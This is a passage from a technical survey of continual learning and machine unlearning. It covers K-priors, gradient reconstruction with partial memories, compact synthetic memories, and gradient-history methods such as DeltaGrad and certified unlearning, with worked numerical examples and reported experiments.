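For example, suppose a model predicts $\theta x$, with half the squared error as its loss, inputs 1, 2 and 3, targets 1, 2 and 2, and $\lambda = 1$. The squared inputs add up to 14, and the products of inputs and targets add up to 11. The past gradient is therefore $14\theta - 11 + \theta = 15\theta - 11$, which is zero at $\theta_* = 11/15$, or about 0.73. The K-prior with all three inputs has the gradient $14(\theta - 11/15) + (\theta - 11/15)$, which is also $15\theta - 11$.

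Swaroop points out that training with the K-prior takes as much computation as retraining from scratch when every input is in memory. The exact result is mainly useful as a starting point for analyzing smaller memories, because it shows what each missing input contributes to the error.

### The old model has to be fully trained

The derivation fails if training stopped before the gradient reached zero. If training stopped at $\theta_s$, the K-prior's gradient is $\nabla L(\theta) - \nabla L(\theta_s)$. In the three-point example, stopping at 0.5 leaves a gradient of $-3.5$. The K-prior's gradient is then $15\theta - 7.5$, which pulls the parameter towards 0.5 instead of 0.73.

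This is a serious restriction for online learning. A learner that sees each example once seldom reaches a minimum, and developers often stop training neural networks early. K-priors are a better fit for a learner that trains on each task until it converges.

Because the error is the same at every $\theta$, the learner can correct it by saving its final gradient, one number per parameter, and adding it to the K-prior's gradient. This also works for the one-parameter logistic regression from the first section, with $x = 2$, the answer yes and no ridge penalty. At $\theta = 0$ the model predicts 0.5 and the gradient is $-1$. At $\theta = 2$ it predicts 0.982, so the soft label contributes $2 \times (0.982 - 0.5) = 0.964$, and adding the saved $-1$ gives the correct value, $-0.036$. Extrapolating from the saved gradient and second derivative gave $+1$. The correction works here because the learner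 kept the input and could recompute the curvature as $\theta$ changed.

The derivation also assumes that the score is linear in the parameters, that the loss is the standard one for the model, and that the learner has the old ridge weight. In a sequence of tasks, the optimum after each task becomes the $\theta_*$ of the next K-prior, so any error from an incomplete memory carries over. Swaroop therefore restricts the analysis to two tasks.

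### Soft labels compared with true labels

Suppose the learner in the three-point example can store only one input and keeps the input 3. The K-prior's gradient is then $9(\theta - 11/15) + (\theta - 11/15) = 10\theta - 7.33$. Replaying the same point with its true label and the usual ridge penalty gives $3(3\theta - 2) + \theta = 10\theta - 6$.

| Method | Gradient at $\theta = 0$ | Gradient at $\theta_* = 11/15$ | Minimum |
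|---|---|---|---|
| Training on all the old data | $-11$ | 0 | 0.73 |
| K-prior, all inputs | $-11$ | 0 | 0.73 |
| K-prior, input 3 only | $-7.33$ | 0 | 0.73 |
| Replay, input 3 only | $-6$ | 1.33 | 0.60 |

At the old optimum, the model predicts 0.73, 1.47 and 2.2 for the three points, which is too low for the first two and too high for the third. Their gradients are $-0.27$, $-1.07$ and $0.60$, and the ridge penalty adds $0.73$, which brings the total to zero. Replaying only the third point keeps the two positive terms but drops the negative ones that cancelled them, so the learner moves to 0.60 even without new data. With soft labels, the error at $\theta_*$ is zero for each point separately, so the gradients of any subset also sum to zero there.

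Giving the replayed point more weight doesn't fix this. With a weight of 14/9, input 3 contributes as much curvature as all three points together. The K-prior with this weight is exact again, but replay has a gradient of 1.67 at the old optimum, which is worse than before.

Soft labels do not always bring the learner closer to full retraining, though. Suppose a new example has input 1 and target 0. Retraining on all four points gives $\theta = 0.688$, the K-prior with input 3 gives 0.667, and replay gives 0.545. If the new target is 3 instead, retraining gives 0.875, the K-prior 0.939 and replay 0.818, so replay is slightly closer. Both methods understate the curvature of the old loss, so the new example moves the parameter too far. Replay also pulls the parameter down, which partly cancels the overshoot when the target is 3.

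The errors at $\theta_*$ vanish only if all the soft labels come from the finished model, which is not the case in Dark Experience Replay. A K-prior with all inputs has the same minimum as joint training, so it allows any improvement on old tasks that joint training would bring. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's objection that holding old predictions fixed rules out such improvement therefore doesn't apply to it.

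### The error from a partial memory

With only some of the inputs in memory, the true past gradient minus the K-prior's gradient is

$$e(\theta; M) = \sum_{i \notin M} \phi_i\big[h(f_i(\theta)) - h(f_i(\theta_*))\big].$$

This is the reconstruction error. In the three-point example, with only input 3 in memory, it is $5(\theta - 11/15)$, or $-3.67$ at $\theta = 0$. The error is always zero at the old optimum and grows as the model's predictions on the missing inputs change.

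Ideally, the learner would store the inputs whose predictions are going to change most, but it has to choose them before the new data arrive. Swaroop therefore approximates the error for small moves:

$$e(\theta; M) \approx \Big[\sum_{i \notin M} h'(f_i(\theta_*))\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top\Big](\theta - \theta_*).$$

The matrix in brackets is the missing inputs' share of the Hessian at $\theta_*$, so the learner should keep the inputs that contribute most to the Hessian. One way to rank them is by leverage scores, which account for how the inputs' features overlap. A rule that needs much less computation is to keep the inputs with the largest $h'(f_i(\theta_*))$, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to the score. In logistic regression this is $p(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. It equals 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99 or 0.01, so the rule selects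 inputs near the decision boundary.

Ranking inputs by $h'$ takes little computation, but it doesn't account for the size of the features. In linear regression $h'$ is 1 for every input, so inputs 1, 2 and 3 rank equally, even though input 3 accounts for 9 of the 14 units of curvature. However, when Swaroop compared the two rankings in an earlier continual learning method, leverage scores took more computation and did not do significantly better. Both rankings are limited because they depend on the old model's predictions. An input that the old model classified confidently ranks low, even if training on the new data later reverses that prediction.

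Jung and colleagues use the same prior with a few weighted synthetic vectors in place of real stored inputs. Alternatively, the learner can keep the missing inputs' share of the Hessian and add a quadratic penalty, $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta_*)^\top G\,(\theta - \theta_*)$, where $G$ is the matrix in the approximation above. In the three-point example, $G = 5$, and combining input 3 with this penalty recovers the past gradient exactly. With no inputs in memory, only a quadratic penalty on the parameters remains, like the one in Elastic Weight Consolidation.

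Swaroop tested the combination on handwritten digits, split into five tasks of two digits each. With two images per task, it reached 99.15% accuracy, compared with 96.8% for the plain K-prior and 98.8% for an online version of Elastic Weight Consolidation. The quadratic penalty alone therefore did better than a very small memory alone. With 40 images per task, the combination reached 99.4% and the plain K-prior 99.26%. All these scores are close to 100%, so they are weak evidence about harder problems. *Improving Continual Learning by Accurate Gradient Reconstructions of the past* combines a quadratic penalty with two types of replay for the same purpose.

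### The extra term in deep networks

A deep network's score is not linear in its parameters, so the slope $\nabla f_i(\theta)$ takes the place of the fixed features $\phi_i$ and changes during training. Let $r_i = h(f_i(\theta_*)) - y_i$ be the residual, the old model's error on example $i$. Repeating the derivation with all inputs in memory now leaves a difference:

$$\nabla L(\theta) - \nabla K(\theta) = \sum_i r_i\big[\nabla f_i(\theta) - \nabla f_i(\theta_*)\big].$$

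Because the gradient is zero at $\theta_*$, the residuals cancel when each is multiplied by its slope at $\theta_*$. At other parameters the slopes are different, so the residuals generally leave an extra term in the gradient. This term is large for examples that the old model got badly wrong, and it grows as the slopes change.

For instance, suppose a model predicts $\theta^2$ for a single example with target 3, and the ridge weight is 4. The optimum is $\theta_* = 1$, where the prediction is 1 and the residual is $-2$. The slope of the prediction is 2 at $\theta_*$ and 4 at $\theta = 2$. At $\theta = 2$, the true gradient is $4 \times (4 - 3) + 4 \times 2 = 12$, while the K-prior gives $4 \times (4 - 1) + 4 \times (2 - 1) = 16$. The true gradient minus the K-prior's is $-4$, which equals the residual at $\theta_*$ times the change in slope, $-2 \times 2$.

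Khan (2025), in *Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction*, obtains the same term in the loss, as the residual times the gap between the network's score and its linear extrapolation from $\theta_*$. The learner should therefore use true labels when replaying examples in memory with large residuals, and soft labels for the rest. The two sets must not overlap, or the learner would count some examples twice.

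The extra term almost disappears when a network fits all its training data, because the residuals are close to zero. But the soft labels are then nearly the same as the true ones, so a K-prior has little advantage over replaying the same points.

It disappears when the only trainable layer is a linear last layer. Training only such a layer is a common way to adapt large models with little compute. In one experiment, *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (2026) freezes an image network trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and trains a linear layer on top of it for ten tasks from CIFAR-100. Like a K-prior, its method stores the model's outputs on a set of inputs at the end of each task and penalises later changes to them, but only along the directions in which forgetting is concentrated. This leaves the outputs free to change in all other directions.

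Khan also relates K-priors to methods that store curvature. A probabilistic learner keeps a distribution over parameters, which represents each past loss by a simpler approximation. When new data arrive, the learner must correct for the difference between the true losses and these approximations. If the distribution stores only the average parameter values, the approximations are linear in the parameters, and for linear models the correction is the K-prior's penalty on changed predictions. If it also stores the full curvature, the correction is smaller, and for linear regression it is zero, as in the opening one-parameter example.

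### Distillation

K-priors resemble knowledge distillation, in which a new model, the student, learns from the predictions of an already trained one, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to compress a large network into a smaller one. The student's loss typically gives a weight of $\gamma$ to the true labels and $1 - \gamma$ to the teacher's predictions. Its gradient is

$$\sum_i \nabla f_i(\theta)\big[h(f_i(\theta)) - y_i\big] - (1 - \gamma)\sum_i r_i\,\nabla f_i(\theta),$$

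where $r_i$ is now the teacher's residual. The first sum is ordinary training on the true labels. The second reduces the influence of examples that the teacher got wrong. Suppose a photograph of a cat has the label "dog" by mistake, and the teacher gives "dog" a probability of 10%. Ordinary training would push the student's probability for "dog" towards 100%, but with $\gamma = 0$ the target is 10%.

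Distilled students often do better than the same network trained from scratch, even when the teacher has the same architecture. Swaroop takes this as a sign that the extra term in deep K-priors, which also comes from the residuals, might be harmless or even helpful. That is plausible for accuracy, but the term doesn't improve the gradient reconstruction. When the goal is to match full retraining, as in machine unlearning, the extra term is still an error.

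The similarity is still useful in practice. In distillation, developers often divide the scores by a number greater than 1, called the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. This makes the soft labels less extreme, so they show more clearly which wrong classes the teacher gave higher probabilities. The same adjustment improves K-priors on harder image tasks.

### Removing data with the same formula

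To remove examples, the learner subtracts their losses from the K-prior and minimises

$$K(\theta) - \sum_{k \in \text{removed}} \ell\big(y_k, h(f_k(\theta))\big).$$

For a generalised linear model with all the old inputs in memory, this gives the same result as retraining without those examples. Removing the third point from the three-point example leaves a gradient of $15\theta - 11 - (9\theta - 6) = 6\theta - 5$. The minimum is at $\theta = 5/6$, which is also the optimum for the first two points alone. The learner needs the removed example's true label here, unlike when it adds data.

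A partial memory is riskier for removal than for adding data. With only input 3 in memory, the same removal gives $\theta = 1.33$. With only input 2, it has no solution, because the K-prior has a curvature of 5 and subtracting the third point's loss removes 9, so the objective keeps falling as $\theta$ moves further in either direction. One safeguard is to put the examples due for removal into the memory first. For each of them, the subtracted loss then exactly cancels the curvature of its soft-label term and leaves a constant gradient of $-r_k\phi_k$. The other inputs and the ridge penalty supply the remaining curvature.

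There is also a shortcut that takes a single step. Khan shows that replacing the old losses with quadratic approximations at $\theta_*$ gives the influence function, a standard estimate of how much one example affected a model:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} \approx \theta_* + H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_k(\theta_*),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the objective without the removed example. In the three-point example, $H = 6$ and the third point's gradient at $\theta_*$ is 0.6, so the new parameter is $0.73 + 0.1 = 0.83$. The step is exact for squared loss because the Hessian is constant. For logistic regression it is approximate, and the K-prior is more accurate if its memory is large enough.

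### Experiments on Adult, USPS and CIFAR-10

Swaroop compared K-priors with full retraining and with replay after four kinds of change: adding data, removing data, changing the ridge weight, and switching to a simpler model. K-priors and replay used the same stored inputs, those with the largest $h'$.

The task on the Adult data set is to predict individuals' income from their records. Each run used logistic regression on a random sample of 1,610 records. With as little as 2% of the past data in memory, about 30 records, K-priors stayed very close to full retraining when adding data, removing the 100 records with the largest $h'$, or changing the ridge weight. Switching to a simpler set of features was harder, but K-priors still did much better than replay.

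USPS is a set of 7,291 small images of handwritten digits, which the models had to classify as odd or even. The changes here were more drastic because a whole digit was added or removed at once. When logistic regression learned the digit 9 after training on the others, K-priors came close to full retraining even with small memories. When the task was to remove the digit 8, K-priors needed 5% of the past data to stay near 90% accuracy, while replay needed 10%.

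A neural network with one hidden layer gave similar results on USPS, despite the extra term. K-priors also needed far less computation. The table gives the number of backward passes, in thousands, that the network needed to reach 97% accuracy from random parameters. A backward pass computes the gradient for one example. K-priors and replay each had 10% of the past data. A dash means the method never reached 97%.

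| Change | Full retraining | Replay | K-prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the digit 9 | 1,900 | – | 330 |
| Remove the digit 8 | 1,800 | 340 | 120 |
| Change the ridge weight | 2,700 | – | 54 |
| Switch to a smaller network | 3,124 | – | 68 |

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to replay, because inputs near the decision boundary are not a representative sample of the old data, and training on them with true labels misrepresents that data. On the Adult data, however, neither choosing the points at random nor giving them more weight clearly improved replay.

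The experiments also compared K-priors with a quadratic penalty that uses the Hessian at the old optimum. Adding the digit 9 changed the predictions so much that the old Hessian no longer applied, and the penalty did worse than the K-prior. The penalty did better on MNIST, a larger set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, where the new data were a random tenth of the whole set. With a random split, the old model has already seen very similar data, so good accuracy is weak evidence that a method can reconstruct the past gradient.

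This makes the results on CIFAR-10 more disappointing. The network had trained on 90% of the images and only had to add the other 10%. K-priors beat replay, but even with half of the past data in memory, they fell further short of full retraining than on the smaller data sets. Using a temperature narrowed the gap. The missing inputs and the network's changing slopes both cause errors here, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

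Distillation on CIFAR-10 needed much less memory. Swaroop trained a smaller network on the true labels of the whole data set and on a larger network's soft labels for a few selected images. Adding soft labels for only 1% of the images made the smaller network more accurate than training on the true labels alone.

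## Smaller memories and deeper networks

K-priors did worst on CIFAR-10, where the memory left out some of the old inputs and the network's slopes also changed during training. In a deep network with a partial memory $M$, the errors from these two causes add up:

$$\nabla L(\theta) - \nabla K(\theta) = \underbrace{\sum_{i \notin M} \nabla f_i(\theta)\big[h(f_i(\theta)) - h(f_i(\theta_*))\big]}_{\text{missing-input error}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i} r_i\big[\nabla f_i(\theta) - \nabla f_i(\theta_*)\big]}_{\text{residual error}}.$$

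The residual error covers all the old examples, stored or not. *Improving Continual Learning by Accurate Gradient Reconstructions of the past* (Erik Daxberger and colleagues, 2023) adds a correction for each error and trains the whole network. Jung and colleagues instead keep the features fixed, which removes the residual error. They then look for a very small memory that keeps the missing-input error low.

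### A correction for each error

Swaroop used handwritten digits to test a K-prior plus a quadratic penalty for the inputs outside the memory. The combined prior of Daxberger and colleagues extends this method with replay with true labels, which corrects the residual error of the stored examples.

The earlier $\theta^2$ example had a target of 3, a ridge weight of 4 and a residual of $-2$ at $\theta_* = 1$. Suppose we add a second example, with target 1, for which the model predicts $\theta$. The old model fits it exactly, so the optimum stays at 1. The learner stores only the $\theta^2$ example. At $\theta = 2$ the true past gradient is $4 + 1 + 8 = 13$, and the prior approaches it as follows.

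| Terms in the prior | Gradient at $\theta = 2$ | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Pull towards $\theta_*$ | 4 | 9 |
| Plus the soft label for the stored example | 16 | $-3$ |
| Plus the quadratic penalty for the missing example | 17 | $-4$ |
| Plus the residual correction for the stored example | 13 | 0 |

The quadratic penalty exactly corrects the error from the missing example, but adding it increases the total error. This is because the error it removes had partly cancelled another error of opposite sign.

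Replay with the true label can overcorrect. Replacing the soft label, 1, with the true one, 3, lowers the stored example's gradient from 12 to 4, a drop of 8 when only 4 is needed. The surplus of $-4$ is the example's gradient at $\theta_*$, which the learner can compute from the snapshot and subtract. If every example with a residual is in memory, the learner can instead use the ordinary ridge penalty, which pulls towards zero. Here that penalty contributes 8 instead of 4, and the total is again 13.

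In the conference talk *How to Build Machines That Adapt Quickly*, Khan (2024) matches the terms to different kinds of examples. Soft labels suit ambiguous examples, true labels suit examples with large residuals, and the quadratic penalty is good enough for easy examples, whose predictions change little.

The learner has to fill its memory before the new data arrive, so Khan suggests storing the examples whose deletion would change the current model most. This change is estimated as the prediction error times the variance of the prediction. Unlike ranking by $h'$, this method can give a high rank to an example that the old model gets wrong with great confidence.

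### Whole networks on ImageNet

The largest test used about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, split at random into ten tasks of 100 classes each. Daxberger and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million parameters, for 40 passes on each task. The network received the task number with each test image. The memory held between 200 and 10,000 randomly chosen images per task, or at most 7.5% of the data.

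Soft labels alone did poorly with small memories. Accuracy improved as the memory grew, peaked when it held 3.8% of the data, and then began to fall. Adding the quadratic penalty helped with small memories but not large ones. Adding true-label replay as well raised accuracy substantially, to 78%, when the memory held 7.5% of the data. At that size, the full combination also forgot less than the simpler methods as the number of tasks grew.

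Daxberger and colleagues suspect that soft labels got worse with large memories because the residual error builds up from task to task, and more stored examples contribute to it. The formula above only partly supports this. At a given $\theta$, the residual error covers all the old examples, so storing more of them doesn't directly increase it. A larger memory could also do harm by removing a missing-input error that had been cancelling part of the residual error, as in the two-example model. True-label replay should help under either explanation, so we can't use its success to decide between them.

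On ImageNet and two smaller benchmarks, Split-CIFAR and Split-TinyImageNet, the combination reached more than 80% of the performance of joint training with less than 10% of the past data. This is useful but far from the exact recovery that K-priors achieve in linear models, and it is only indirect evidence about gradients. Khan gives more direct evidence from model merging, which combines the parameters of separately trained models. When researchers used merging to add five data sets to a language model trained on film reviews, reducing the mismatch between old and new gradients also reduced the test error.

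### Why singular vectors make the best memory

Ten thousand images per task is still a lot to store. When the features are fixed, a much smaller memory can work. It doesn't have to contain real examples, because the old model can compute a soft label for any input, including one that was never in the data.

Khan and Swaroop (2021), in *Knowledge-Adaptation Priors*, derived the ideal memory for a generalised linear model. Apart from the ridge term, the gradient the memory must reproduce is $\sum_i \phi_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the change in the model's prediction for old input $i$ since $\theta_*$. This sum is a linear combination of the inputs' feature vectors. If each input has two features, the sum is a pair of numbers, and two well-chosen vectors can reproduce it even for a million inputs.

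The singular value decomposition finds suitable vectors. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix whose columns are the old feature vectors, and write it as

$$\Phi = \sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k u_k v_k^\top.$$

The singular vectors $u_k$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 in feature space. The singular value $s_k$ measures how far the inputs extend along $u_k$, and $v_k$ gives each input's share. $K$ is the rank of the data, the number of independent directions in it, and it can't exceed the number of features. The gradient becomes

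$$\sum_i \phi_i d_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k\,(v_k^\top d)\,u_k,$$

so $K$ memory vectors are enough, given the right weights.

Real inputs could also span the same space, provided that $K$ of them point in independent directions. The advantage of singular vectors is clearest when there is room for only $M$ vectors, fewer than $K$. The learner then keeps those with the largest singular values, and the size of the reconstruction error is

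$$\sqrt{\sum_{k=M+1}^{K} s_k^2\,(v_k^\top d)^2}.$$

Khan and Swaroop think this is probably the smallest error that any memory of $M$ vectors can achieve. If the remaining singular values are small, dropping their vectors adds little error.

### Why the exact weights need the lost data

In a K-prior, the memory vector $u_k$ with weight $w_k$ contributes $w_k u_k\,[h(u_k^\top\theta) - h(u_k^\top\theta_*)]$ to the gradient. Setting this equal to the $k$-th term of the sum gives

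$$w_k = \frac{s_k\, v_k^\top d}{h(u_k^\top\theta) - h(u_k^\top\theta_*)}.$$

For linear regression, the numerator and denominator are both proportional to $u_k^\top(\theta - \theta_*)$, so the weight is always $s_k^2$. The three-point example with inputs 1, 2 and 3 has one feature, so the rank is 1 and one synthetic input is enough, as it would be for a million old inputs. The singular value is $\sqrt{1 + 4 + 9} = \sqrt{14}$, and the memory is a single input of 1 with a weight of 14. An unweighted input of $\sqrt{14}$, about 3.74, gives the same gradient. The old model, with $\theta_* = 11/15$, predicts about 2.74 for it, and this pair gives the gradient $14(\theta - 11/15)$. The ridge penalty adds $\theta - 11/15$, for a total of $15\theta - 11$, which is the true past gradient.

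For logistic regression, the weight changes with $\theta$. Suppose the inputs are again 1, 2 and 3, with the answers yes, yes and no, so that the optimum is $\theta_* = 0$. A single memory input of 1 must have a weight of nearly 14 close to $\theta = 0$, but 10.2 at $\theta = 1$ and 6.5 at $\theta = 3$. Computing these weights requires $d$, the change in the prediction for every old input. A learner would need the old inputs to compute $d$, and with them it could calculate the past gradient without a memory.

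### Matching Hessians

Jung and colleagues get round this by choosing fixed weights at the end of each task. They look for memory vectors and weights that reproduce the curvature of the past loss. For linear regression, the condition is

$$U_{\text{new}} W_{\text{new}} U_{\text{new}}^\top + \epsilon I = \Phi_{\text{new}}\Phi_{\text{new}}^\top + U_{\text{old}} W_{\text{old}} U_{\text{old}}^\top.$$

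The columns of $U$ are the memory vectors, $W$ is a diagonal matrix of their weights, and $\epsilon$ allows for a small error. The right-hand side depends only on the new task's features and the old memory, so the learner can discard each task's data after updating the memory. If the first task has inputs 1 and 2, its memory has a curvature of 5. A second task with input 3 adds 9, which gives 14, the same total as before.

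Matching the gradient at one point would not determine the memory, because the gradient has only one number per parameter and each vector in the memory has just as many. The Hessian has far more numbers, and for linear regression, matching it once is enough for exact recovery.

This guarantee does not hold for logistic regression. The method multiplies each input's contribution to the Hessian by $p(1-p)$, the sensitivity of its prediction, and matches the Hessian only at the parameters where training on the latest task ended. In the logistic example above, an input of 1 with a weight of 14 matches the true Hessian at $\theta_* = 0$, and so does an input of $\sqrt{14}$ with a weight of 1. But at $\theta = 1$ they give gradients of 3.23 and 1.78, before the ridge term, while the true value is 2.35. Errors can also build up over tasks, because the learner computes the old memory's curvature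 at the new parameters after fitting that memory at the old ones.

The remaining step is to solve the matching condition. Principal component analysis finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors. Its probabilistic version assumes that each vector $t_i$ arose as

$$t_i = U W^{1/2} z_i + e_i,$$

where $z_i$ is a list of independent random numbers with variance 1 and $e_i$ is noise with variance $\epsilon$ in every direction. Under this assumption, the covariance of the vectors is $UWU^\top + \epsilon I$, which is exactly the left-hand side of the matching condition. So Jung and colleagues treat the new features and the old memory vectors, suitably scaled, as the data and fit $U$ and $W$ to them by maximum likelihood. The fitting alternates between two steps: it estimates the $z_i$ from the current memory vectors, and then adjusts the memory vectors so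 that they predict the data better.

A direct singular value decomposition would solve the same equation, but it can be numerically unstable. In a test on handwritten digits with linear regression and five tasks, the probabilistic method reached 69.7% accuracy with 10 vectors per task, compared with 63.9% for the direct decomposition. With 320 vectors per task, the direct decomposition was slightly more accurate, at 82.8% compared with 81.5%.

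### Split-ImageNet with frozen features

The main experiment also used ImageNet in ten tasks of 100 classes, but Jung and colleagues trained only a logistic regression classifier. Its inputs were 768 features per image from a frozen vision transformer pretrained with CLIP, a method for learning from images and their captions.

| Method | Memory, as a share of the data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | 0.3% | 30% |
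| Compact memory | 0.3% | 60% |
| Compact memory | 2% | 74% |
| Joint training on all the data | – | 77.6% |

Compact memory doubled the accuracy of replay with the same amount of memory, which is a large gain. However, the replay buffer was a random sample, so the comparison doesn't show how compact memory would do against carefully selected examples. On another benchmark, where each task scrambles the pixels of handwritten digits differently, the advantage was small and disappeared as the memory grew. With features from a smaller transformer, compact memory beat replay by 52.2% to 49.0% at a memory size of 1%, but replay led by 62.3% to 61.3% at 10%.

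The memories on Split-ImageNet were also much larger than the theoretical optimum. The training set has 1,281,167 images, so 0.3% is about 3,800 vectors and 2% is about 25,600, while the rank can't exceed 768. One reason for the difference is that the classifier has 1,000 classes. To recover the gradient exactly, each memory vector would need a separate weight for every class, but the method uses a single weight per vector and matches only the sum of the classes' Hessians. The weights also stay fixed as the parameters change. Both final memories had enough vectors to match the summed Hessian, so the 17.6-point gap at 0.3% probably comes from these approximations more than from having too few vectors.

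Jung and colleagues state that their method is currently limited to the last layer of a network with frozen features. If the earlier layers also train, an old image's features change. The learner can't update a memory vector to match, because the vector is a list of 768 features with no corresponding image to pass through the changed layers.

Treating the slopes of the whole network as features doesn't solve the problem either. They change during training, which brings back the residual error. The memory saving might also disappear, because a ResNet-18 has more parameters than ImageNet has images, so the rank could be as large as the number of images. Each memory vector would have 11 million entries, or 44 MB. If most of the singular values were tiny, far fewer vectors might be enough, but the theory doesn't guarantee this.

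### How much synthetic vectors reveal

Anyone who reads the memory can see a stored example in full, but synthetic vectors can reveal much less. For example, the input $\sqrt{14}$ could have come from 1, 2 and 3 or from any other numbers whose squares add up to 14.

This protection is weakest for unusual people. Suppose three people have the features $(1, 0)$, $(2, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$, and a fourth has $(0, 5)$. The memory then consists of $(\sqrt{14}, 0)$ and $(0, 5)$. It combines the first three people's features into one vector, which hides their individual values, but it contains the fourth person's features unchanged because everyone else's second feature is zero.

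An adversary who sees the memory twice can also compare the two versions. If a single new example changes the one-feature memory from $\sqrt{14}$ to $\sqrt{30}$, the new input must have been 4 or $-4$, since the squares differ by $30 - 14 = 16$. Updates that cover many examples reveal only their combined curvature.

The practical method may also reveal training data. Jung and colleagues start the fitting from real feature vectors of the new task, and for Split-ImageNet they ran only ten rounds, so some memory vectors may stay close to the examples they started from. When the features were raw pixels, memory vectors displayed as images looked like digits or blends of digits. Revealing the general shape of a handwritten 3 is harmless, but in a face recognition system each class is a person, so the memory could reveal what someone looks like.

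The experiments measured accuracy and running time, not privacy. A direct test of privacy would measure how often an adversary, given either a compact memory or a replay buffer, could tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The two memories should support equally accurate models, since a compact memory can be smaller for the same accuracy. Even a good result would only cover the attacks tested, because compression without added noise does not provide differential privacy.

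## Stored training histories: recomputing a run from saved parameters and gradients

Instead of past data points, a learner can save the parameters and gradient at each step of training. This full history stays useful for longer than a single saved gradient, because a slightly different run stays close to the original and so always has a saved gradient nearby. People mostly use these histories to work out how training would have gone with different data, for example without a data point that someone has asked to delete.

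### Replaying a run without the deleted examples

A K-prior removes data with the help of one snapshot and the old inputs. Wu, Dobriban and Davidson (2020), in *DeltaGrad*, use snapshots from the whole run. During training, their algorithm saves the parameters $\theta_t$ and the full gradient $\nabla L(\theta_t)$ at every step $t$. To delete a set $R$ of examples, it goes through the run again from the same starting point. If the new run has reached $\theta'_t$, the gradient over the remaining examples is

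$$\nabla L(\theta'_t) - \sum_{i \in R} \nabla \ell_i(\theta'_t).$$

The sum takes little computation when $R$ is small. The first term covers the whole data set, so DeltaGrad estimates it from the saved gradient:

$$\nabla L(\theta'_t) \approx \nabla L(\theta_t) + B_t(\theta'_t - \theta_t).$$

Here $B_t$ approximates the Hessian. Every few steps, DeltaGrad calculates the full gradient exactly and records the differences between the two runs' parameters and between their gradients. L-BFGS, a standard method, then estimates the curvature from the latest of these differences. It starts with one typical curvature for all directions and corrects it where the differences give better information.

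DeltaGrad can be applied to the three-point example from the section on K-priors, where the full gradient is $15\theta - 11$. Starting from 0 with a step size of 0.05, the original training run moves to 0.55 and then to 0.6875. A new run without the third point moves to 0.25 first. DeltaGrad computes the full gradient there exactly, which gives $-7.25$, while the saved gradient at 0.55 is $-2.75$. The gradients differ by $-4.5$ and the parameters by $-0.3$, so the curvature is 15. The new run's next step takes it to 0.425. DeltaGrad estimates the full gradient there from the saved gradient at 0.6875, which is $-0.6875$, and gets $-0.6875 + 15 \times (0.425 - 0.6875) = -4.625$. Subtracting the third point's gradient, $-2.175$, leaves $-2.45$, the exact gradient that retraining would use.

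The estimate is exact here because the curvature is constant. For other models, it works because the extrapolation is short. If $r$ of the $n$ examples are deleted, the two runs stay within a distance proportional to $r/n$ of each other. Wu and colleagues prove that DeltaGrad's error shrinks faster than $r/n$, so for small deletions it produces a model much closer to the retrained one than the original model was. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction.

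In tests with logistic regression on four data sets, deleting up to 1% of the examples left DeltaGrad's parameters within 0.0001 of the retrained ones, with almost identical accuracy. DeltaGrad was 6.5 times as fast as retraining on a collection of texts, but only 2.6 times as fast on handwritten digits and 1.6 times as fast on simulated particle collisions. With a small neural network, it was only 1.4 times as fast. Because the network's loss is not convex, DeltaGrad computed exact gradients throughout the first quarter of the run and at least every second step after that.

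Wu and colleagues chose the deleted examples at random, which may have made the test too easy. Mercuri and colleagues point out that people may be more likely to request deletion once they know a model's decision about them. Deletions concentrated on one kind of person would make the two runs differ more than random deletions would.

DeltaGrad also needs the full training set, even though it stores gradients. Its exact steps use all the remaining examples, and every step uses the deleted ones. It therefore suits only organisations that still have their training data when a deletion request arrives.

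### One correction vector per example

Most of this work can take place before anyone asks for a deletion. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, estimate for each example $u$ how the run would have differed without it. The estimated difference $a_t$ starts at zero and changes at each step by the rule

$$a_{t+1} = (I - \alpha H_t)\,a_t + \alpha \nabla \ell_u(\theta_t),$$

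where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on the current batch. The last term applies only when $u$ is in the batch, and it reverses the step that $u$ caused. The first term carries earlier differences forward. Software can compute the product $H_t a_t$ for little more than the price of a gradient, without ever building the matrix.

At the end of training, the operator stores the final vector for every example. To delete $u$, the operator adds its vector to the parameters, along with random noise to hide the remaining error. To delete several examples, the operator adds the vector for each one. Deletion uses no training data.

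The vectors can be added together because $H_t$ includes every example in the batch, whichever ones people later ask to delete. But retraining without $u$ would also remove $u$'s curvature. If the three-point model trains to convergence, the correction for the third point is $0.6/15 = 0.04$, which gives a parameter of 0.77, while retraining gives 0.83. This is an extreme case, because the third point supplies 9 of the 15 units of curvature. The error is negligible for one example in a thousand, but it grows when many people ask for deletion.

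The noise provides $(\epsilon, \delta)$-certified removal if the operator can bound the error. For strongly convex losses, Qiao and colleagues derive a bound that falls exponentially with the number of updates, assuming the step size shrinks by a fixed factor with each one. With a constant step size, the error in the three-point example stays at 0.06 no matter how long training lasts.

Their main speed test deleted 20% of the training images of handwritten digits, one at a time, from a network with 21,840 parameters. The additions took 0.027 seconds, while retraining took about 690 seconds in total, about 26,000 times as long. Accuracy was 91.5%, 2.25 points below the retrained model's. Preparing the vectors took another 534 seconds, so the method saved little computation overall. Its main advantage was that this preparation happened beforehand, so deletion requests could be handled almost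 immediately.

The guarantee was also very weak for this network, with $\epsilon = 100$ and $\delta = 0.1$. Since $e^{100}$ is more than $10^{43}$, this puts practically no limit on how much the unlearned model can differ from a retrained one. The logistic regression test had a meaningful limit, with $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.001$.

Storage is the other difficulty. The vectors for the small network took up 0.08 GB, which at four bytes per number covers only about 1,000 images. All 60,000 digits would need 5.2 GB, and the vectors for an 11-million-parameter ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet would need 56 TB.

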